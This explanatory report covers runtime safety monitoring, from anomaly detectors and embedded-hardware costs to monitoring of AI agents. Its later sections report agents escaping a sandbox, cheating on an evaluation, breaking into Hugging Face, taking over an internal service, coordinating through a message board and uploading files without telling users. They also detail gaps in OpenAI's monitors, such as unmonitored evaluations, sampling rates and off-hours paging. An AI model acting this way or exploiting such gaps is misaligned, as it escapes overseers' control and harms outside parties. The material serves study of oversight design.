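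An anomaly detector can raise coverage by catching failures that are missing from the hazard list. In the earlier example, 20% of dangerous failures were missing from the list and coverage was 80%. Coverage would rise to 88% if an anomaly detector increased the share of unlisted failures caught from 10% to 48%, the share of image errors that the three landing monitors caught together. This assumes that unlisted failures are as easy to detect as those image errors and that the alarm comes in time. The detector would also cause many false alarms.

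Designers who choose what an anomaly detector measures can end up writing another hazard list. The landing monitor measured four image properties, in effect a list of four ways an image could be strange, and it worked for noise but mostly failed for frosted blur. SAFE and ReAP learn from failed runs, so their designers have to collect failures first. FIPER doesn't need failed runs, but its design assumes that failures come with both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions.

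A policy that confidently does the wrong thing in an ordinary scene breaks that assumption. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar gap in the consistency check of a monitor called Sentinel. The check compares successive plans, so it can't detect a robot that keeps making consistent plans without getting closer to finishing its task. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress from video. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and detect errors only once they are visible.

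Designers can catch more failures by raising an alarm when any one signal is abnormal, but this also causes more false alarms. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, with 75 failed and 75 successful runs, an alarm from either part of ReAP caught 62 failures, missed 13 and interrupted 21 successful runs. Requiring alarms from both parts caught 41 failures and interrupted 6 successful runs.

Even a correct anomaly alarm doesn't determine what the system should do next. The response to a ground-collision alarm is to pull up, but a car that detects an unusual input may need to brake, pull over or stay where it is. On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers detected that the first false angle reading was abnormal, but their response still allowed the dive.

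## The computing cost of monitoring on embedded hardware

The neural networks in anomaly detectors need far more computing power than a rule that compares two numbers. Cars and robots run their monitors on embedded hardware, which means computers built into the machine, and these usually run the control software too. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that a correct safety decision can still be useless if computing it delays the response when milliseconds matter.

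### What a monitor uses

A monitor uses computing time before it checks anything, because the instrumentation has to copy readings and pass them to the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) measured this overhead with empty monitors that returned immediately. On an Apple M3 Pro, a laptop chip, instrumentation added 696 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) to an operation that had taken 223 µs. In another test, an operation took 298 µs with no monitors and 1,167 µs with eight. The tests used Python programs for AI agents. Compiled code in a car would probably be faster, but copying each value would still take time.

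Moving data to a monitor can take more resources than checking it. One distance reading and one speed reading of four bytes each, sent 100 times a second, add up to 800 bytes a second. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 20 frames a second produces about 124 million bytes a second. A classic CAN bus, the network that connects many of a car's computers, carries at most 125,000 bytes a second, so a monitor on that network can check the distance and speed readings but not the video.

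A monitor needs memory to check rules about the past. Suppose it averages a sensor's readings over ten minutes, and the sensor delivers 100 readings a second. If the monitor stores every reading in four bytes, it needs 240,000 bytes, which is more memory than many small embedded processors have.

The check itself may be a single comparison or thousands of simulations. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that its rule checks take microseconds on an Apple M4 Pro, another laptop chip, not counting the time for running the language model. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, present a monitor for rules about probability, such as "the chance of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds must be at least 99%". The monitor generates many versions of the readings that fit the sensor's known errors, and counts how many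 satisfy the rule. The number of versions it needs is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5% and ε at one percentage point, N is about 18,400. At 1 µs per version, that takes 18 milliseconds. But an error of one point is too large for a rule with a 99% threshold, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as long, or 1.8 seconds.

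Simpler rules take much less time to check. On a server with an AMD EPYC 7763 processor, SENTIL checked 100,000 readings against a rule that a value must stay above 10 in 8.1 milliseconds, or about 0.08 µs per reading. An older tool, RTAMT, took 280 milliseconds. SENTIL also used less memory than RTAMT on all five rules in the comparison. Its memory use depends on the longest time span in the rule and does not grow as the system runs, whereas RTAMT keeps every reading.

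### Why averages mislead

Engineers plan for a task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware. Running the task many times gives only the longest observed time, which may be shorter than the worst case. To find a true upper limit, engineers have to analyse every path through the code and every delay in the processor, such as waiting for main memory while another program is using it.

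When Jäger and colleagues tested their decision module on a physical robot, its slowest run took about 147 times as long as the average. Over 81,749 runs on the robot's Intel Core i7-12700TE processor, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Even the slowest run fitted easily within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle. It would have overrun a cycle with only 3 milliseconds to spare, although the average run would have used less than 1% of that spare time. Jäger and colleagues say the gap between the average and the worst case calls for a formal timing analysis.

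The gap between average and worst-case slowdown can be even wider in ordinary software. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) covers the test suites of 1,437 Python projects. With one monitoring algorithm, the tests took on average 34 times as long as they did without monitoring, and 5,500 times as long in the worst project. A monitor this slow would be unsuitable for a brake controller, but the figures show that an average can be a poor predictor of the slowdown in a particular program.

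Some efficient algorithms are fast only on average. To check that a reading has stayed above a limit for the last 1,000 steps, a monitor needs only the lowest of those readings. SENTIL's method keeps a list of the readings that could still become the lowest. When a new reading arrives, it deletes every stored reading that is higher, so one low reading can trigger many deletions. But it adds each reading once and deletes it at most once, so the average work per reading is small.

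But if the gap to the car ahead widens steadily for 1,000 readings, the monitor keeps all of them on its list, because each could become the lowest once the earlier ones expire. If another car then cuts in and the new reading is lower than all of them, the monitor has to delete all 1,000 in one step, so it does the most work just as the danger appears.

### A control cycle with 3 milliseconds to spare

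Suppose the example car's computer repeats its control cycle every 10 milliseconds, and the control software can take up to 7 milliseconds. That leaves 3 milliseconds for the monitor. The monitor has 200 checks that can take 20 microseconds each, so it needs 4 milliseconds.

Control and monitoring together can then take 11 milliseconds. If the computer finishes each cycle before starting the next, it falls another millisecond behind every time. After 100 such cycles its commands are 100 milliseconds late, and the car travels 2 metres during that delay. Tests on an empty road might not reveal the problem. If each check takes only 10 microseconds when few objects are nearby, the monitor needs 2 milliseconds and both tasks fit within the cycle.

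The operating system's priorities determine which program is delayed. If the control software runs first, it meets its deadline, but the monitor finishes late or not at all when the computer is busy. Running the monitor first can make the control software miss its deadline. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019), in *A Multilevel Cybersecurity and Safety Monitor for Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that monitoring overhead can disrupt the monitored program's schedule. Schwenger adds that even when the monitor runs elsewhere, sending data to it can make an almost fully loaded control processor miss deadlines.

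The monitor could run half its checks in each cycle, which would take 2 milliseconds and keep the whole cycle to at most 9 milliseconds. Each check would then run every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10, so the car might travel up to 0.2 metres further before the monitor detects a violation. This is small compared with the 33 metres at which the car has to begin its response. If the monitor took 2 seconds to detect a violation, the car would travel 40 metres in that time.

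Designers can also run the most urgent checks more often. If 50 of the 200 checks concern distance and braking, running them in every cycle takes 1 millisecond. Alternating between two groups of 75 for the other 150 adds 1.5 milliseconds per cycle. The total is 2.5 milliseconds per cycle, and the urgent checks still run every 10 milliseconds.

### Sampling and overhead budgets

A monitor that responds to every event needs more processor time in cycles when more messages arrive. If each message takes 5 µs to process, a burst of 1,000 messages takes 5 ms. A time-triggered monitor reads the latest values at fixed times, however many messages have arrived. Its processor time is predictable, but it can miss anything that begins and ends between two readings. Designers can avoid this by storing the messages until the next reading, but the monitor then needs enough memory and processor time for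 the largest burst.

Another solution is a fixed overhead budget. The monitor in the car could run checks until it had used 3 milliseconds, then stop and continue in the next cycle. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) cites work by Huang, Seyster and colleagues, who call this "controllable overhead". The controller meets its deadline, but the monitor skips the most checks when the system is busiest, which may also be when it is in most danger. A statistical model can estimate what happened during the gaps, but the verdict is then only a probability.

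Hardware can also limit how much a monitor observes at once. Processors have counters for internal events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory, and unusual counts can reveal malicious software. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, notes that an embedded processor may let a monitor watch only a few counters at a time. A complex program for interpreting the counts also takes processor time from the software it is meant to protect.

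### Languages that limit memory in advance

RTLola, the monitoring language Schwenger describes, rejects any rule whose maximum memory use it can't determine before the system runs. One such rule is that every request must be granted within one second.

RTLola treats each sequence of values, such as speed readings, as a stream. The memory for a stream s, in bits, is

μ(s) = n|T| + Σ dᵢπ|Tᵢ|.

Here n is the number of past values that other calculations need, and |T| is the size of each value. The sum covers sliding windows, such as "the average over the last ten minutes". Window i lasts dᵢ seconds, the monitor evaluates it π times a second, and |Tᵢ| is the memory needed to store a summary of the readings between two evaluations.

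If the monitor calculates the ten-minute average once every 100 seconds, it needs six summaries. Each holds an average and a count, at four bytes each, so the window needs 48 bytes instead of the 240,000 needed to store every reading.

In exchange, the monitor checks such windows only at times fixed in advance. Schwenger's rule for a barometer allows 9 to 11 readings a second, and RTLola checks it once a second. Suppose the barometer delivers 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings in four successive half-seconds. The monitor checks two full seconds with 10 readings each and raises no alarm, although the middle two half-seconds together contain 14. Checking twice a second would catch this case and require one more summary.

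RTLola's compiler also determines which calculations each event will trigger and which of them can run in parallel, but not how long they will take, because that depends on the hardware. Schwenger reports that RTLola's interpreter, which developers use to test rules before compiling them, takes 1.5 µs per event.

Copilot, a monitoring language that Perez, Goodloe and Dedden describe in a tutorial, involves a similar trade-off. Its compiler produces C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and does a limited amount of work at each step, but engineers still have to determine how long that code takes to run on their chosen processor.

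A monitor with a fixed memory limit might discard data it will need later. A compiler for Lola, a simpler relative of RTLola without real-time features, generates monitors in Rust and adds annotations for a separate verification tool. The tool can then prove that the monitor reaches the same verdicts with limited memory as it would with a complete history.

### Monitors on their own chips

A monitor on a separate chip can't take processor time from the controller. Designers often use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Schwenger notes that such a monitor shares only the power supply with the controller and can evaluate many rules in parallel with almost no extra overhead. In *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, Baumeister (2020) compiles RTLola rules into FPGA circuits that need no operating system. This is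 possible because RTLola limits the memory a monitor needs, so the monitor can fit on a chip of fixed size.

Schwenger describes a monitor that checks a small set of rules comparing two speed sensors. On a Xilinx ZC702 development board, it used 10,700 lookup tables (the small blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic) and 1,735 bits of memory. It drew 144 microwatts when idle and about 1.7 watts at its peak. Running at peak power for an eight-hour shift, it would use about 14 watt-hours. A second processor like the one on Jäger and colleagues' robot, rated at 35 watts, could use up to 280 watt-hours in the same time.

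The chip space a rule needs varies widely. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) reports that one rule in TeSSLa, another stream language, used 319 of the 17,600 lookup tables on a small Xilinx Zynq-7000 chip. It estimates that ten safety-critical computers in a car, with three rules each, would need less than 90% of that chip. But Schwenger's rules for two speed sensors alone would take about 61% of the same chip's lookup tables, so the estimate holds only for fairly simple rules.

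A monitor on a separate chip still needs data from the system. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes how the developers of R2U2, a monitoring system for unmanned aircraft, put the monitor on an FPGA that was already part of the aircraft. The monitor read sensor values from the internal data bus without sending anything. This required no changes to the flight software and no added hardware. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, report that RTLola has also worked on unmanned aircraft. On the German Aerospace Center's superARTIS, engineers placed an RTLola monitor next to the data logger, which already received everything the monitor needed.

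A monitor that only listens to the bus misses anything the computers don't send over it. FPGAs are also slower, larger and less energy-efficient than chips made for a single purpose, according to *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026). The connection between an FPGA and a processor has limited capacity even when both are on the same chip. Changing the rules requires building a new circuit, which usually takes more than 30 minutes for an RTLola specification, according to Schwenger.

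### Doing the hard calculations beforehand

Jäger and colleagues' decision module is fast because most of the computation happens before the robot moves. A laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 7 155H processor needed about 100 minutes per configuration of the fallback controller to calculate the states from which the controller could recover. The researchers tried 24 configurations, which would take about 40 hours in sequence. While driving, the robot only has to predict its next state and check whether that state lies in a stored region.

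The stored regions are valid only for the conditions the designers considered. The robot's regions cover paths up to a certain curvature, and a change to its wheels or motors could require a new calculation.

Calculating the regions during operation would take current conditions into account, but Jäger and colleagues explain that accurate methods are usually too slow. It is also hard to guarantee that they finish within one control cycle. Safety filters, which calculate the smallest correction to each unsafe command, have the same problem on many machines because their solving time is hard to limit. Some designs attempt the calculation anyway and switch to a stored safe plan if time runs out, so a slow calculation reduces performance rather than safety.

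Predictive monitors and neural-certificate monitors both calculate during operation, and their published times include checks of 700 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

### Large models on small computers

Robot policies that follow written instructions are often large neural networks called vision-language-action models, which may leave little computing power for a monitor. *Offload or Overload* (2026) compares how long such a model takes to produce a short sequence of movements on a data-centre chip and on two embedded computers.

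| Hardware | Time per sequence | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (data centre) | 60 ms | 80% |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor (embedded) | 144 ms | 80% |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin (embedded) | 440 ms | 30% |

*Offload or Overload* attributes the drop in accuracy on the Orin to the delay. Another model it tested did not fit on the Orin. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running such models efficiently, reports a similar delay of about 470 milliseconds on the Orin for a different model. In that test, the robot carried out seven movements before using a new camera image. On the smaller Jetson Orin Nano, a compact model still took 353 to 457 milliseconds in typical runs.

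Most published times for learned monitors come from machines much more powerful than embedded hardware. *Foresight* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts the camera features a robot arm's planned movements will produce, then uses them to estimate the risk of failure. Each check took 183 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. Two networks with a combined 1.3 billion parameters accounted for almost all of that time, while the failure detector took 0.08 milliseconds. The monitor runs once every 16 control steps, or every 0.8 seconds at 20 steps a second, so on the H200 it finishes each check in time.

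Foresight might be too slow on the robot. The model in the table took about seven times as long on the Orin as on the A100. If Foresight slowed down by the same factor, each check would take about 1.3 seconds, and the corridor robot would travel more than a metre in that time. The 1.3-second estimate is rough and probably too low, because the H200 is faster than the A100 and the monitor would have to share the Orin with the robot's own model.

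A monitor can avoid most of this computation by reusing calculations the robot's policy has already made. SAFE, for example, takes the policy's internal features as its input, so it adds only a small detector. However, this makes the monitor less independent of the policy. If the policy's features leave out a glass door, the monitor has no information about the door either.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes another very small monitor that takes 0.026 milliseconds per check on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation chip. Even if it ran 100 times slower on an embedded computer, each check would take less than 3 milliseconds. By contrast, Liu and colleagues note that many monitors based on vision-language models have billions of parameters and need far more computation than small monitors that check every step.

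Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested four networks that forecast safety violations, such as a taxiing aircraft straying from the centreline. Three of them produce the whole forecast at once and took about 2 milliseconds on average, whether they forecast 3 seconds ahead or 12. The fourth, DeepAR, builds its forecast one step at a time and took about 10 milliseconds to forecast 12 seconds ahead from 36 seconds of past data. It took considerably more time with a longer record. Sharifi points out that the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a contest for self-driving racing cars, allows a control cycle of at most 10 milliseconds.

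The most demanding network used 700 megabytes of memory at its peak, which Sharifi calculates is 17.5% of the memory on a Jetson Nano, NVIDIA's least powerful embedded graphics computer. This suggests that the networks would fit in a small robot's memory, but they might not run fast enough there. The published times are also averages, so individual runs may have taken longer.

### Fast detectors that call slow models

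A robot can combine a small detector that runs all the time with a large model that runs only when needed. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, AESOP, and its tests on drones and simulated cars. A small language model turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, and the detector compares this list with those from earlier normal operation. If none of those is similar enough, the detector calls a large language model, which judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses a response.

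For example, a drone might encounter burning debris on its landing pad. The detector would flag the scene as unfamiliar, and the large model could redirect the drone to land in a nearby field. If the unfamiliar object were harmless, the drone could carry on.

The detector runs 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin. Sinha and colleagues say this is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. If each check takes the full twentieth of a second, a GPT-4 query would take about 18 seconds.

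The drone needs to stay safe while it waits for the large model to answer. Its planning software assumes that the answer will arrive within K time steps. Until then, the software chooses only movements from which the drone can still continue its mission or reach any of the available safe areas.

A fast vehicle can travel a long way during this wait. If the large model needs 2 seconds, the example car covers 40 metres before it gets an answer, and it then needs 27 metres to brake. Ignoring other delays, the fast detector would have to raise the alarm 67 metres from the obstacle. If the car braked gently at 2 metres per second squared while waiting, it would cover 36 metres and slow to 16 metres per second. It would then need 18 metres to stop and keep the 2-metre rule, so the alarm could come at 54 metres.

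This design is safe only if K is a true upper limit. Sinha and colleagues say a simple field test can be enough to establish an upper limit on typical network delays. But a lost connection could exceed any typical delay, so the vehicle also needs a timer that automatically starts a safe response after K steps.

The fast detector also has to raise few false alarms, because each one triggers the large model. The designers set its threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of normal scenes. At 20 checks a second, accepting 95% would cause an average of one false alarm a second, and the large model would run continuously. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require accepting about 99.9986% of normal scenes, which makes the detector more likely to miss real anomalies.

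A large model that runs only after a fast detector raises an alarm can't catch the failures that the detector misses. The robot monitor Sentinel runs its vision-language model alongside its fast consistency check. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the consistency check caught only 12% of the failures in which a robot steadily did the wrong thing, so a vision-language model triggered by that check would never have examined most of them. With both monitors running, Sentinel caught 88% of failures and raised false alarms in 11% of successful runs.

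## Monitoring AI agents that act through software

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and sending messages. A robot keeps moving while a slow monitor finishes a check, but the software around an AI agent can hold each command until the check is done. If the agent issues a command to delete a file, the file stays intact however long the check takes. Late detection is therefore partly a design choice for these agents, as it is for Schneider's security monitors, which can block a message before it is sent.

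Delaying an action while a monitor checks it can do harm. If an agent is about to restart an overloaded server, customers can't use the server until the check finishes. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for instance when it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another. Databases avoid this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A monitor can check the whole group just before it takes effect.

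### Before, during or after an action

Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database and email a report to the manager. The agent works for an hour and takes 600 actions, one every six seconds. Checking an action takes two seconds.

If the software checks every action before running it, the checks add 20 minutes to the hour's work. If only five of the actions are irreversible and the software checks just those, the checks add ten seconds. But the designers then have to list the irreversible actions, and they may miss some.

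A monitor can also check the agent's output while the language model is producing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). A command has no effect until the model has finished writing it and the software runs it, so a fast detector can prevent the action if the software waits for the detector's result. If the software doesn't wait, the alarm may come just after the action.

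A turn is everything an agent does between receiving an instruction and handing control back. Reviewing a turn only after it ends doesn't slow the agent, but it delays detection. If the agent deletes the wrong records five minutes into an hour-long turn, the review begins 55 minutes and 550 actions later.

| Check | Time the agent waits | When the alarm comes | What is left to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
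| Before every action | 20 minutes | Before the action takes effect | Nothing |
| Before irreversible actions only | 10 seconds | Before the action takes effect, if it is on the list | Harmful actions that were not on the list |
| During output, without holding the action | Almost none | Shortly before or after the action | Perhaps one or two actions |
| After the turn | None | Up to an hour after the action | Up to 600 actions |

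A single review at the end can also take much less computation than a check before each action. An action may look harmful only in light of earlier ones, so a thorough check has to consider the whole history. Over a 600-step turn, a monitor that rereads the history before each action reads 180,300 steps in total, while a single review reads 600. Software can avoid some of this work by storing intermediate results.

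OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, lists four layers of internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the alerts. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks the training of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's own use of its coding agent Codex, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes between checks.

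OpenAI lets the monitors lag behind the agents during training so that the run doesn't have to wait for every investigation. It also leaves an agent's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, because penalising flagged behaviour could teach models to hide misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both monitoring and safeguards that block actions, so the company doesn't rely on late reviews alone.

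### Actions that nobody can undo

The value of a late review depends on what people can still repair. If an agent deletes a shop's database at 3 p.m. and the last backup was at midnight, the shop can restore most of its records but loses 15 hours of changes. If the agent also had permission to delete the backups, the shop may lose all of them.

Sending data is harder to reverse, because an owner can delete a public copy of a file but not the copies that other people have already downloaded. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes agents that put files on a public file-hosting site although their task required them to use only local files. In another case, an agent uploaded a file without telling the user, so that it could cite the file as a source. A leaked password is partly reversible. The owner can cancel it to prevent further use, but this doesn't undo anything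 someone did with it before then.

Designers can make some actions reversible for a limited time. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. This grace period must be longer than the detection delay plus the intervention time. If it takes up to 90 minutes to detect and stop a mistake, the ten-minute hold on emails is too short, but 30 days for deleted records is more than enough.

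### One alarm and two boundaries

In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The two steps can take an hour, during which the shop's agent would take another 600 actions. That hour doesn't include any time before the system flags the activity.

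The company was responding to an incident in July, when its agents left their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions to their test. Some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report, the breach took place between 11 and 13 July, but the company didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the breach began.

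OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its newer monitors switched on. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alarm would have been too late to prevent the escape but would have left time to prevent the break-in. It would also have been too late to stop an agent from sending out a confidential file in its first minute outside the sandbox.

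The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that responders could have interrupted the agents well before they reached external services. Whether that is right depends on which services OpenAI means. According to its technical report, agents opened a public web page on 8 July, at least two days before the breach. Unless the replayed alarm came more than two days before the breach, it was too late to stop the agents from opening that page.

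OpenAI also ran the replay itself, with hindsight. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

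### The September case

A case from September is better evidence, because the monitors were running during live training. A model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while training was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune.

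Eighteen minutes is fast for an investigation, but an agent sending one megabyte a second could transfer about 900 megabytes in the first 15 minutes. The case also doesn't show how often the monitors work, because a company can only report the escapes it knows about.

These times don't apply to everything OpenAI monitors. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is enabled. But Diario TI reports that only training of the most advanced models can trigger a page at any hour. Paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic and limited to working hours for other alerts. The Hugging Face breach began on a Saturday, during an evaluation. If an alert unrelated to training the most advanced models came at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, it would wait 63 hours, about twice the 30 hours of warning in the replay.

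Automatic responses would shorten such waits. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work without waiting for a person to act. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

### The warning in June

An early alarm helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a cybersecurity tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

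The agents continued, and late on 4 July their activity caused an outage in an internal service. Another alarm followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that the agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, 22 days after the June warning.

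In June, the detection stage worked but the decision stage failed. The June alarm came more than ten times as long before the breach as the replay's alarm did, so the replay's 30 hours would have helped only if responders had decided differently.

The right decision in June was harder to see at the time than it is now, because a cybersecurity evaluation asks agents to attack software and some suspicious activity is normal. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

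The August rule makes pausing the default when staff can't rule out a serious violation. It might have changed the outcome, but only if OpenAI had classed the June alert as serious enough and staff hadn't dismissed it as normal for that kind of test.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

A monitor that judges each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. The shop's agent might have permission to read customer records, save files in a shared folder and publish files from that folder on the shop's website. Each action is a normal part of its work, but if the agent saves customer records in the folder and then publishes that file, it makes the customers' addresses public.

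A designer who foresaw that an agent might publish customer records could forbid publishing any file that contains them. But with 50 kinds of action there are 125,000 possible sequences of three, too many for anyone to examine in advance. A rule about the outcome, such as "customer data must not leave the shop", covers many of these sequences, as long as the monitor can recognise customer data.

The July incident also began with small steps. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking whether other agents had a file it was missing. Similar notes developed into a message board, which agents later used to coordinate their work. A request for a missing file gives little cause for alarm, and a monitor that read only one agent's record would have missed most of the exchange.

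OpenAI's later layers cover more of the sequence. The investigative agent can read an agent's whole history, and the automated investigation compares that history with network logs and earlier incidents. This should catch more harmful sequences, but a monitor that needs several steps to recognise a pattern flags it only after some of those steps have taken effect.

Monitors can also miss misbehaviour because they aren't switched on where it occurs. According to Diario TI, the July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. By October, the company was monitoring every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to monitor may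 have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found, but the two organisations didn't test the later changes.

For much of the rest of its traffic, OpenAI uses the activation probes to select what the reviewer examines. Because the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, the company also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If a harmful sequence were spread over 20 separately sampled, unflagged pieces of activity, the reviewer would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one, but it might see only a harmless-looking piece. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate the system's coverage.

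### The cost in computing and staff

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. The estimate covers the whole system, from the classifiers that run at every token to the automated investigators, so the classifiers alone use less.

Monitoring takes less compute when a lightweight detector decides which work gets a full review. Suppose a probe adds 1% to the compute an agent uses and a full review adds 50%. If the probe flags 10% of the work and the reviewer also checks a random 5% of the rest, the reviewer examines 14.5% of the work. The total overhead is then about 8%, compared with 50% for reviewing everything. OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic directly to the reviewer, without probes, so monitoring them probably takes more compute.

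Probes need little compute for the same reason as the SAFE detector for robot arms, and they depend on the monitored model in the same way. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes them as an efficient way to detect reward hacking in real time, where reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Unlike the computer in a car, a data centre can add processors or make an agent wait, so the limit on monitoring is usually cost rather than a fixed deadline.

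Staff time is harder to add. Suppose a company monitors a million turns a day and one in 1,000 causes a false alarm that reaches a person. If each alarm takes ten minutes, the 1,000 alarms would occupy about 21 people for an eight-hour day. Diario TI reports that OpenAI can't page staff around the clock for all its work because of false alarms.
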